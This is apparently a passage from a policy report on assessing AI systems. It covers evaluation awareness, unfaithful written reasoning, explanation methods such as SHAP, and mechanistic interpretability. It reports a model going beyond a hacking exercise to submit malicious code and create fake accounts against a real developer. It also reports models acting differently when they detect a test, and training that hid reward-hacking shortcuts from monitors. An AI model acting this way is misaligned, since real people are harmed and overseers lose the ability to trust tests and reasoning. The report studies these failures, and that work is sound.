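Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked it to classify them. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

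The difference can be much larger with a developer's own tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own records, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It was much more likely to label simulated deployments, which start from real conversations, as real use.

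Both studies asked the model directly, so they measured what it can recognise, not what it notices unprompted. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is no substitute for asking. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so a tester who counted only mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

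Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that some models behave differently when they detect a test. A model may try harder to pass and so look safer than it is. It may also comply more readily with a harmful request because the consequences don't seem real, and so look more dangerous than it is.

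Some experiments point to the first effect. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes how Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarises work by Goodfire and AISI that found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

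Other experiments found little effect or the reverse. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed evaluation awareness in two models to see whether they had been hiding a preference for their own survival. The measured preference did not rise in either model, and in one it fell from 33% to 22%. In another study, researchers added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of eight open-weight models, or removed them, and found mostly small shifts in the answers.

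Part of the explanation may be that models draw different conclusions when they recognise a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied Qwen3-32B on requests it might be expected to refuse. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability than when it treated it as a test of its safety. An assessor therefore can't tell from the overall rate of awareness whether a result is too good or too bad.

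Li and colleagues recommend that developers report, alongside each test's results, how easily a model can recognise that it is being tested. This would help the AI Office judge the evaluations that Article 55 requires for the most capable models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

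The hiring company that rents a language model can more easily hide a test from it. The company can use real CVs in the same format its customers use and send them one at a time. The input then contains no sign of a test, and the model cannot compare two copies of a CV that differ only in the applicant's name.

### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

AISI faced this problem after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's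 software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, carried out for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. They counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

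| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 look far safer, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they would act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Both rates were much higher for the newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had only become better at spotting the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according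 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The results fit both explanations, and repeating the same exercises would not show which is right.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more often than it would on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still count the attacks as misbehaviour, because the model went beyond its instructions. In July, Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real.

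The two scores of zero also need careful interpretation. Opus 5.5 had 300 clean runs, which gives a 3/n bound of 1%, but these were three attempts at the same 100 exercises, so the bound could be as high as 3% if the repeats added no information. GPT-5.5 had 500 clean runs, but its zero does not mean the same thing. When it gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier.

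The investigation also compared what models said with what they did. The researchers reconstructed the July incident and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, indicating that the targeted developer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would do harm.

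An assessor who had tested Mythos 5 only by asking it questions would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Question-and-answer tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they are poor evidence of what a model will do during a long task. AISI's experiments covered only hacking exercises, so the gap between a model's answers and its behaviour may be smaller in other kinds of work.

### Is this how regulators approve drugs and aircraft?

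Defenders of behavioural evidence point out that regulators approve many complex products largely on test results. Nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but doctors use them every day because trials and long experience have shown which doses are safe. Defenders ask why a credit network or a language model should have to meet a higher standard.

The comparison with drugs holds in some ways, because drug trials have the same statistical limit. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in 1,000. Regulators accept this and rely on reports after approval to find rarer harms. Finding them can take years. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its American approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

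But a drug trial gives stronger evidence than most tests of AI. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, and an independent regulator examines the results before the drug is sold, whereas the provider of a credit network does its own assessment. The approved drug also stays chemically the same, while a developer may replace a language model within months. Above all, a drug can't react to being in a trial. Researchers often hide who is receiving it from patients and doctors, because they can react. Testers have no dependable way to hide a test from a language model, although simulated deployments come closer than traditional tests.

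Aircraft are a much worse example for the defenders. Regulators generally expect a crash-causing failure in a large passenger aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n formula, a manufacturer relying on tests alone would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead combine tests with calculations about the parts. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. That calculation depends on knowing what the parts do and how they can fail together. Nobody knows this for a large neural network.

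A third product, the diesel car, is the closest match for a model that recognises tests. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers found that emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. This supports the defenders, because a more realistic test solved the problem without anyone needing to understand every part of the engine. However, the software only had to recognise a fixed procedure, while language models can pick up many different clues that they are being tested, and newer models are generally better at it.

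Staged release can cover part of the remaining gap. If a developer first allows 10,000 uses and the failure rate is 0.1%, it should expect about ten failures, and it can fix the problem before a million people are exposed to it. Because these are real uses, the developer doesn't have to guess how people will use the model.

This works only if somebody notices the failures. When the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, it never learns that she would have repaid. Even a developer that keeps full records can miss serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The company missed a fourth, from January 2026, and found it only in August while preparing records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others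 as serious.

Monitoring can also fail because a model's stated reasoning makes a harmful act look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of these incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning justified what it did. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* recommends stronger safeguards after release and standard access for independent evaluators. Such safeguards can limit the damage from recurring failures, but they come too late if the first failure is a disaster.

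## What can explanations of single outputs show?

The bank can use test results to measure how often its network is wrong, but not to explain to a refused applicant why she scored 54. Compliance guides usually recommend four ways to explain a score like hers. The bank can use a model simple enough to read, calculate how much each fact contributed to the score, or find a change that would have reversed the decision. If the system is a language model, the bank can also read the reasons the model writes.

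Only a readable model shows the whole computation. The other methods can support true statements about one case, but people easily read too much into those statements. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches what the model computed, which is close to NIST's principle of explanation accuracy.

### Models simple enough to read

The review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* lists decision trees, rule-based systems and linear models with few inputs as models that people can understand from their structure. The bank's old scorecard is such a model. Its formula is always a faithful explanation of a score, because the bank used that formula to calculate the score.

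Readable models become harder to read as they grow. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions in a row can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endpoints. A loan officer can still follow one applicant's ten answers, which gives her case understanding, but she would struggle to say how the tree treats self-employed people in general.

A concept bottleneck model is a compromise. A network first turns the facts into a few ratings that people chose in advance, and a simple formula turns those ratings into the output. Suppose the bank's version rates each applicant from 0 to 10 on steadiness of income, burden of debt and payment record:

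score = 30 + 3 × steadiness − 2 × debt burden + 2 × payment record

An applicant with ratings of 6, 5 and 8 scores 30 + 18 − 10 + 16 = 54. If the loan officer knows that the applicant has just got a permanent job, she can raise steadiness to 8, which brings the score to a passing 60. But the formula doesn't show why the network rated steadiness at 6. Barez and colleagues add that these models often lose accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something relevant. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, but people can't read that information.

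Buyers should check what a guide means by "interpretable". *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses the word for models that are transparent by design, and "explainable" for methods that explain a model's decisions afterwards. It also connects explainability with "why" and interpretability with "how", the reverse of NIST's usage.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Feature attribution is the usual tool for a network that nobody can read, and its best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes how the model behaves for applications similar to the original.

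SHAP uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In a loan model, the "members" are the facts about an applicant. The software adds the facts one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of default from income and debt alone. For one applicant it gives these estimates:

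- 0.20 with neither fact known;
- 0.10 with only her income known;
- 0.50 with only her debt known;
- 0.30 with both known.

Two facts can come in two orders.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20 |
| Debt first | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 | 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.15 | +0.25 |

The two values sum to +0.10, the difference between the starting estimate of 0.20 and the final estimate of 0.30. This property is called completeness. In general, for a set N of d features and a function v(S) that gives the prediction when only the features in S are known, the Shapley value of feature i is:

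φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S that leaves out i

The credit network's forty facts form 2⁴⁰ sets, or about 1.1 trillion. SHAP software for such a network therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of sets, and the results can vary between runs.

### What may a loan officer conclude?

The officer may conclude that the model's risk estimate for this applicant is ten percentage points above its starting estimate. She may also conclude that, averaged over the two orders, the applicant's debt raised the estimate more than her income lowered it.

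Several other conclusions are tempting but wrong:

- *"Without the debt, her risk would fall by 0.25."* The value compares knowing her debt with not knowing it. To find the effect of paying off the debt, the officer has to enter a debt of zero and run the model again.
- *"A higher income would lower her risk further."* The value describes the income she has, and the model may respond differently to a higher one.
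- *"Debt always adds about 0.25."* Even for this applicant it added 0.20 or 0.30, depending on the order. For someone else it could add nothing.
- *"Her debt makes her likely to default."* SHAP describes the model's estimate. It doesn't show what causes people to default.

A Shapley value of zero can also mislead. If the estimate were instead 0.40 with only debt known and 0.50 with both known, income would lower the risk by 0.10 when it came first and raise it by 0.10 when it came second. Its Shapley value would be zero even though the model uses it both times. An assessor therefore shouldn't accept a zero for postcode as proof that a provider's network ignores postcode.

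### The answer depends on the comparison

The starting estimate of 0.20 came from a baseline, the group with whom the software compares the applicant, which in the example was all applicants. If the bank instead compares her with approved borrowers, who have higher incomes and smaller debts, the model gives 0.04 with neither fact known, 0.08 with income only, 0.20 with debt only and still 0.30 with both. The software now attributes (0.04 + 0.10) / 2 = +0.07 to her income and (0.16 + 0.22) / 2 = +0.19 to her debt.

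Her income now counts against her instead of in her favour, although neither she nor the model has changed. Both results are correct, because her income is good for an applicant but low for an approved borrower. The bank therefore has to say which comparison it made.

The software must also fill in any fact it treats as unknown. It can use values from the whole baseline group, which may create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, or it can use only values from people who share the applicant's known facts. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two approaches generally agree only if the facts are statistically independent, which income and postcode are not. The choice matters to an assessor looking for discrimination, since under the second approach postcode can receive a share of the responsibility even in a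 model that never uses it, simply because it helps predict income.

### Methods that disagree, and a proof about guessing

In 2022, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reported that attribution methods often contradict each other. The researchers compared explanations on real data and interviewed practitioners, 84% of whom had encountered the problem in their daily work. They also ran an online study, in which 86% of responses showed that people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

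Some disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model estimates risk from debt alone, and its estimate rises with debt up to €20,000 and then falls, because most past borrowers with larger debts also had secure jobs. An applicant owes €25,000. Her estimated risk is 0.30, and the average is 0.20. SHAP must give her debt a value of +0.10, the difference from the average. LIME gives it a negative weight, because slightly more debt would lower her estimated risk.

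The same example shows why SHAP can't reliably tell her what to change. Completeness fixes the value at +0.10 whether the model's estimate is rising or falling at €25,000. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are both complete and "linear", meaning that if a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the value it would get alone. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is common for neural networks. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, nobody can guarantee that a user of these methods will do better than random guessing when deciding whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the model responds to small changes in it.

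The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible models, so SHAP may still be a good guide to a particular one. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They suggest choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. For example, the bank can check whether less debt would help an applicant by entering several smaller debts and comparing the scores.

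Sarpong and Commey partly defend attribution. They argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually makes little sense, because each is correct under its own assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. The checklist would make a report easier to check, but a provider could still try several methods and submit the one that makes its system look best. An assessor should therefore ask the provider to commit to a method and baseline before seeing any results. Attributions can also be deliberately manipulated. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which small changes produced almost any desired attribution while hardly affecting the prediction.

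Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for debugging and a first audit. They find it insufficient on its own for explaining how a model computes its output, because it shows which inputs matter but not what the model does with them.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have produced a different result, such as €3,000 less debt on a credit application. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) explains that software usually finds one by searching for an altered application that changes the result while staying as similar as possible to the original. The method takes little computation, works on any model and needs no access to the weights. Most people can understand the explanation, and the Court of Justice has suggested that information of this kind may be enough to explain a credit profile.

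The bank can also check a counterfactual by entering the smaller debt, running the network and seeing whether the score reaches 60. If it does, the counterfactual is true of the network's behaviour, even if nobody knows how the network arrived at either score.

But many counterfactuals can be true at once. The applicant might also have passed with two more years in her job, one missed payment fewer or a different postcode. Which of these counts as the smallest change depends on how the software measures similarity, and there is no agreed way to weigh €3,000 against two years in a job. A bank could choose a measure that never selects the postcode, which would be embarrassing to disclose.

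A counterfactual may also go out of date. If the applicant takes a year to pay off €3,000, other facts about her will have changed by then, and the bank may have retrained its network. Even a correct explanation of the first decision therefore doesn't guarantee the outcome of her next application.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found more positive results. Of 34 studies, 23 reported better diagnoses and four found no significant change. However, many of these studies compared doctors'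 accuracy before and after they used the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, separated the effect of explanations from the effect of predictions. They randomly assigned 4,302 people to classify radiology reports with no AI, with a prediction alone or with a prediction and an explanation. Explanations improved performance. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found a similar result among experts who inspected items using heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model.

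*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the AI Act's high-risk uses. In it, 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation of its fairness. The paper reports that the explanations led to fairer decisions, though the sample was small and recruited online.

Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether a text was deceptive. Similar examples and words highlighted by LIME helped them, but words highlighted at random also reliably improved their decisions. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully.

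Explanations can also do harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system, whether or not it was right. For an overseer under Article 14, this is automation bias. The bank could test for it by giving loan officers thirty old cases, including six with scores it knows to be wrong, and counting how many of the six they catch with and without explanations. A survey asking whether officers like the explanations would not detect this bias.

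### Why attribution over words tells little

Attribution is easiest to interpret when a model has a fixed list of inputs and produces one number. A language model instead takes text of any length and writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose the hiring company's model writes a paragraph about an applicant and then gives her a score of 71. The company could ask what influenced the score, what influenced the whole paragraph, or what influenced a single phrase in it, and each question has a different answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the question changed the results, even with the same model, prompt, answer and attribution method.

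When the model writes "71", it is also processing the paragraph it has just written. An attribution might therefore assign most of the responsibility to the phrase "limited experience" in that paragraph, and the company still wouldn't know what in the CV led the model to write it. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating such a result as an answer about the prompt. If the company instead traces the score directly to the CV, it ignores the paragraph's influence, as Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Their method also traces influence through the model's earlier words, and it improved measured faithfulness by up to 40% on average.

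Words also depend on each other far more than the facts in a loan application do. If the software removes "not" from "did not finish her degree", the meaning is reversed, and if it removes "degree", the result is a broken sentence unlike the text of a real CV. According to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), there is no known well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

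Even a correct heatmap wouldn't show the employer how the model used the text it highlights. If it highlights "2019–2021: parental leave", the employer can't tell whether the model treated the entry as a gap in employment, as evidence of the applicant's sex or just as a pair of dates. The employer would learn more by removing the entry and scoring the CV again.

### Do a model's written reasons match what drives its answer?

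A language model can also write out its reasons, which are easier to read than a heatmap. To test whether these reasons are faithful, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

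Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) made this test well known. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

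Newer models can do much better than the 2025 figures, but an assessor can't assume that a given model does. In a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an employer who sees only the answer may never learn of the real influence. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, though a short answer also has less room to mention anything.

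These percentages are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Planted hints are also artificial, so a model's account of an ordinary hiring decision may be more or less faithful than its account of a hint.

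Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. Google used it to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning of a model that takes shortcuts to earn rewards. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

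If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the change. An assessor who receives written reasoning as evidence should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the content of that reasoning during training.

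Some models may also do more of their reasoning outside the text. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. A model's written reasoning can reveal less as more of its computation happens this way, even if the text is accurate.

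Written reasons can still be useful for monitoring. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that such reasons can reveal dangerous behaviour even if they don't exactly match the model's computation. If a model writes that it plans to break into a server, its monitors have good reason to stop it. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Can an incomplete explanation still be useful?

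Defenders of these methods reply that an applicant needs something she can check or dispute, not a complete account of the network. Suppose the bank tells her that two missed payments lowered her score most, and she finds from her records that one of them belongs to another customer with the same name. The explanation led her to the mistake even though it left out nearly everything about the network.

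This is a strong reply, and it fits Article 86, which gives her only the main elements of the decision. But it depends on the explanation identifying the right facts. If the software had ranked her debt first and left out the missed payments, she would have had no reason to check them. A list of all forty facts the bank held about her would have been a safer way to find this error.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make a more general objection. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That seems absurd, and it suggests that the model is wrong about somebody similar to her. It doesn't show that the model is wrong about her. They reach the same conclusion about counterfactuals, and identify three kinds of evidence that do give a lender reason to reverse a decision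 by its own standards:

- The lender used incorrect facts about her, and the correct ones would change the result.
- Equally good models disagree about her. For example, the bank might train five networks that are equally accurate, of which three would approve her.
- The lender ignored a fact that would outweigh the rest, such as a signed contract for a much better-paid job.

None of these requires anyone to explain the network. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence, but the bank would have to train the extra networks before it could offer the second kind.

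Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are poor at exposing errors in data or computation. They suggest improving counterfactuals by letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The applicant could then change only her postcode, rather than accept the bank's statement about €3,000 of debt. If her score passed 60, she would have a much better reason to complain than the bank's explanation gave her. Article 86 doesn't mention a right to test the system this way, so for now she would probably need the bank's permission.

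## What can mechanistic interpretability show?

If the refused applicant changed only her postcode and her score passed 60, she would know that the network uses postcodes, but not whether it treats them as a sign of house prices or of ethnic origin. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by examining a model's weights and activations.

Mechanistic interpretability methods can often show that a model's activations contain a piece of information, or that a particular component affects a particular output. Developers have used these methods to trace faults to training data and to find signs of misconduct that did not appear in a model's written reasoning. But nobody has produced a complete account of how a large model works, and researchers have no agreed way to check the partial accounts they have. The methods also require white-box access, which assessors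 under the AI Act can obtain only in certain circumstances.

### Probes

Suppose the bank's engineer uses a probe (a small classifier that takes activations as input) to check whether the network's activations contain information about ethnic origin. She has 10,000 old applications from people who stated their origin in a voluntary survey, and 70% of them belong to the largest group. She runs every application through the network and records the activations of the 100 units in its second layer. She trains the probe on 8,000 of these records to predict whether an applicant belongs to the largest group, then tests it on the other 2,000. Always guessing "yes" would be right 70% of the time. If the probe is right 85% of the time, the activations contain information about ethnic origin.

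The network may not use that information. Postcode and occupation are among its inputs, so traces of them will reach the second layer whether or not they affect the score. As a check, the engineer can fit the same kind of probe to a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. If that probe is right 83% of the time, training added very little.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows why such comparisons matter. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because it did not correct for the huge number of statistical tests. The paper cites studies in which probes and several other interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks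 with random weights, which had learned nothing.

A probe can still be useful as an alarm, because an alarm only has to be right often enough. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

### Sparse autoencoders

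A single unit in a large network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It approximates each list of activations, h, as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

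Each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, each f is that feature's strength for the current input, and b is a constant. Training favours accurate approximations in which nearly all the f's are zero. For the 100 units in the credit network's second layer, the autoencoder might learn 2,000 features, of which ten are active for any one applicant. The engineer then looks at the applicants for whom a feature is strongest. If nearly all of them recently became self-employed, she might label it "new business".

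That label is a guess and doesn't establish what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that seemed to represent "green" and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. But when the model was asked for the code that web designers use for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

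Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to pick the one that affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it was given only the text that activated each feature most, and 0.355 when it was also given the words and later features that each one promoted. Labels are therefore weak evidence of what a feature causes unless somebody has tested the feature.

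Barez and colleagues list other defects. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and some fail to activate in cases where a narrower feature activates instead. The features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from different random starting values, so two auditors could extract different features from the same model.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers test whether a component affects an output by copying the component's activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which a language model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt replaces the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, so the model favours "Rome". Researchers measure the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome".

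| Run | Score gap |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 4.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | −1.0 |
| Corrupted prompt, with one component's activation copied from the clean run | 2.5 |

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual measure of a component's effect. If F is the score gap and k is the component, then:

Δ(k) = F(patched) − F(corrupted) = 2.5 − (−1.0) = 3.5

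Researchers often divide this by the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs:

share restored = [F(patched) − F(corrupted)] / [F(clean) − F(corrupted)] = 3.5 / 5.0 = 70%

The component therefore closes 70% of the gap. Because the researcher changed one thing and saw the output change, this is causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot provide. For these two prompts, the component's activation carries information that moves the model most of the way from "Rome" to "Paris".

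Patching results for different components can overlap, so the 70% is not this component's share of the total effect. For example, another component might restore 60% when patched alone, because one passes information to the other, and the two figures would then add up to 130%. The component may also be unnecessary, if others can do the same job when it fails, or it might only pass on a fact that an earlier part of the model retrieved. The result also might not hold for other landmarks.

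The percentage also depends on the unit of measurement. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, a score gap of 4.0 gives "Paris" a probability of 98.2%, a gap of −1.0 gives it 26.9%, and a gap of 2.5 gives it 92.4%. Measured in probabilities, the same component restores (92.4 − 26.9) / (98.2 − 26.9), or about 92%. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between scores and probabilities can change which component looks most important. Some ways of corrupting a prompt also produce activations unlike any in ordinary use, which can make a component seem important when it isn't.

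Researchers cannot identify a whole circuit from high patching scores alone. They also have to check that removing any one component makes the circuit imitate the model less well.

### Circuit tracing

Patching tests components that a researcher has already chosen. Researchers use circuit tracing to find the path from a prompt to an answer. They first train a substitute for parts of the model, with features in place of the original units. They then run one prompt, estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the strongest links as an "attribution graph". Finally, they test the resulting explanation by suppressing features in the original model.

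*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used such a graph to examine an odd result from Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool, and it influenced the final answer more than a feature for the tool's result, which ended in 92. The model had apparently worked out the sum in advance and relied on its own answer.

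That is a good explanation of one output, but many attempts fail. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are mostly successes, so they don't show how well the method would work on a prompt an assessor chose. The substitute only approximates the original model, and anything it misses will be absent from the graph.

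Circuit tracing takes expertise too. Anthropic acknowledges that trained researchers have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs carefully.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to make activations easier to read. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation (here, the list of numbers at one point in the text) and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation. The researchers train the two together to make the recreated activation match the original, and measure their success as:

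share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

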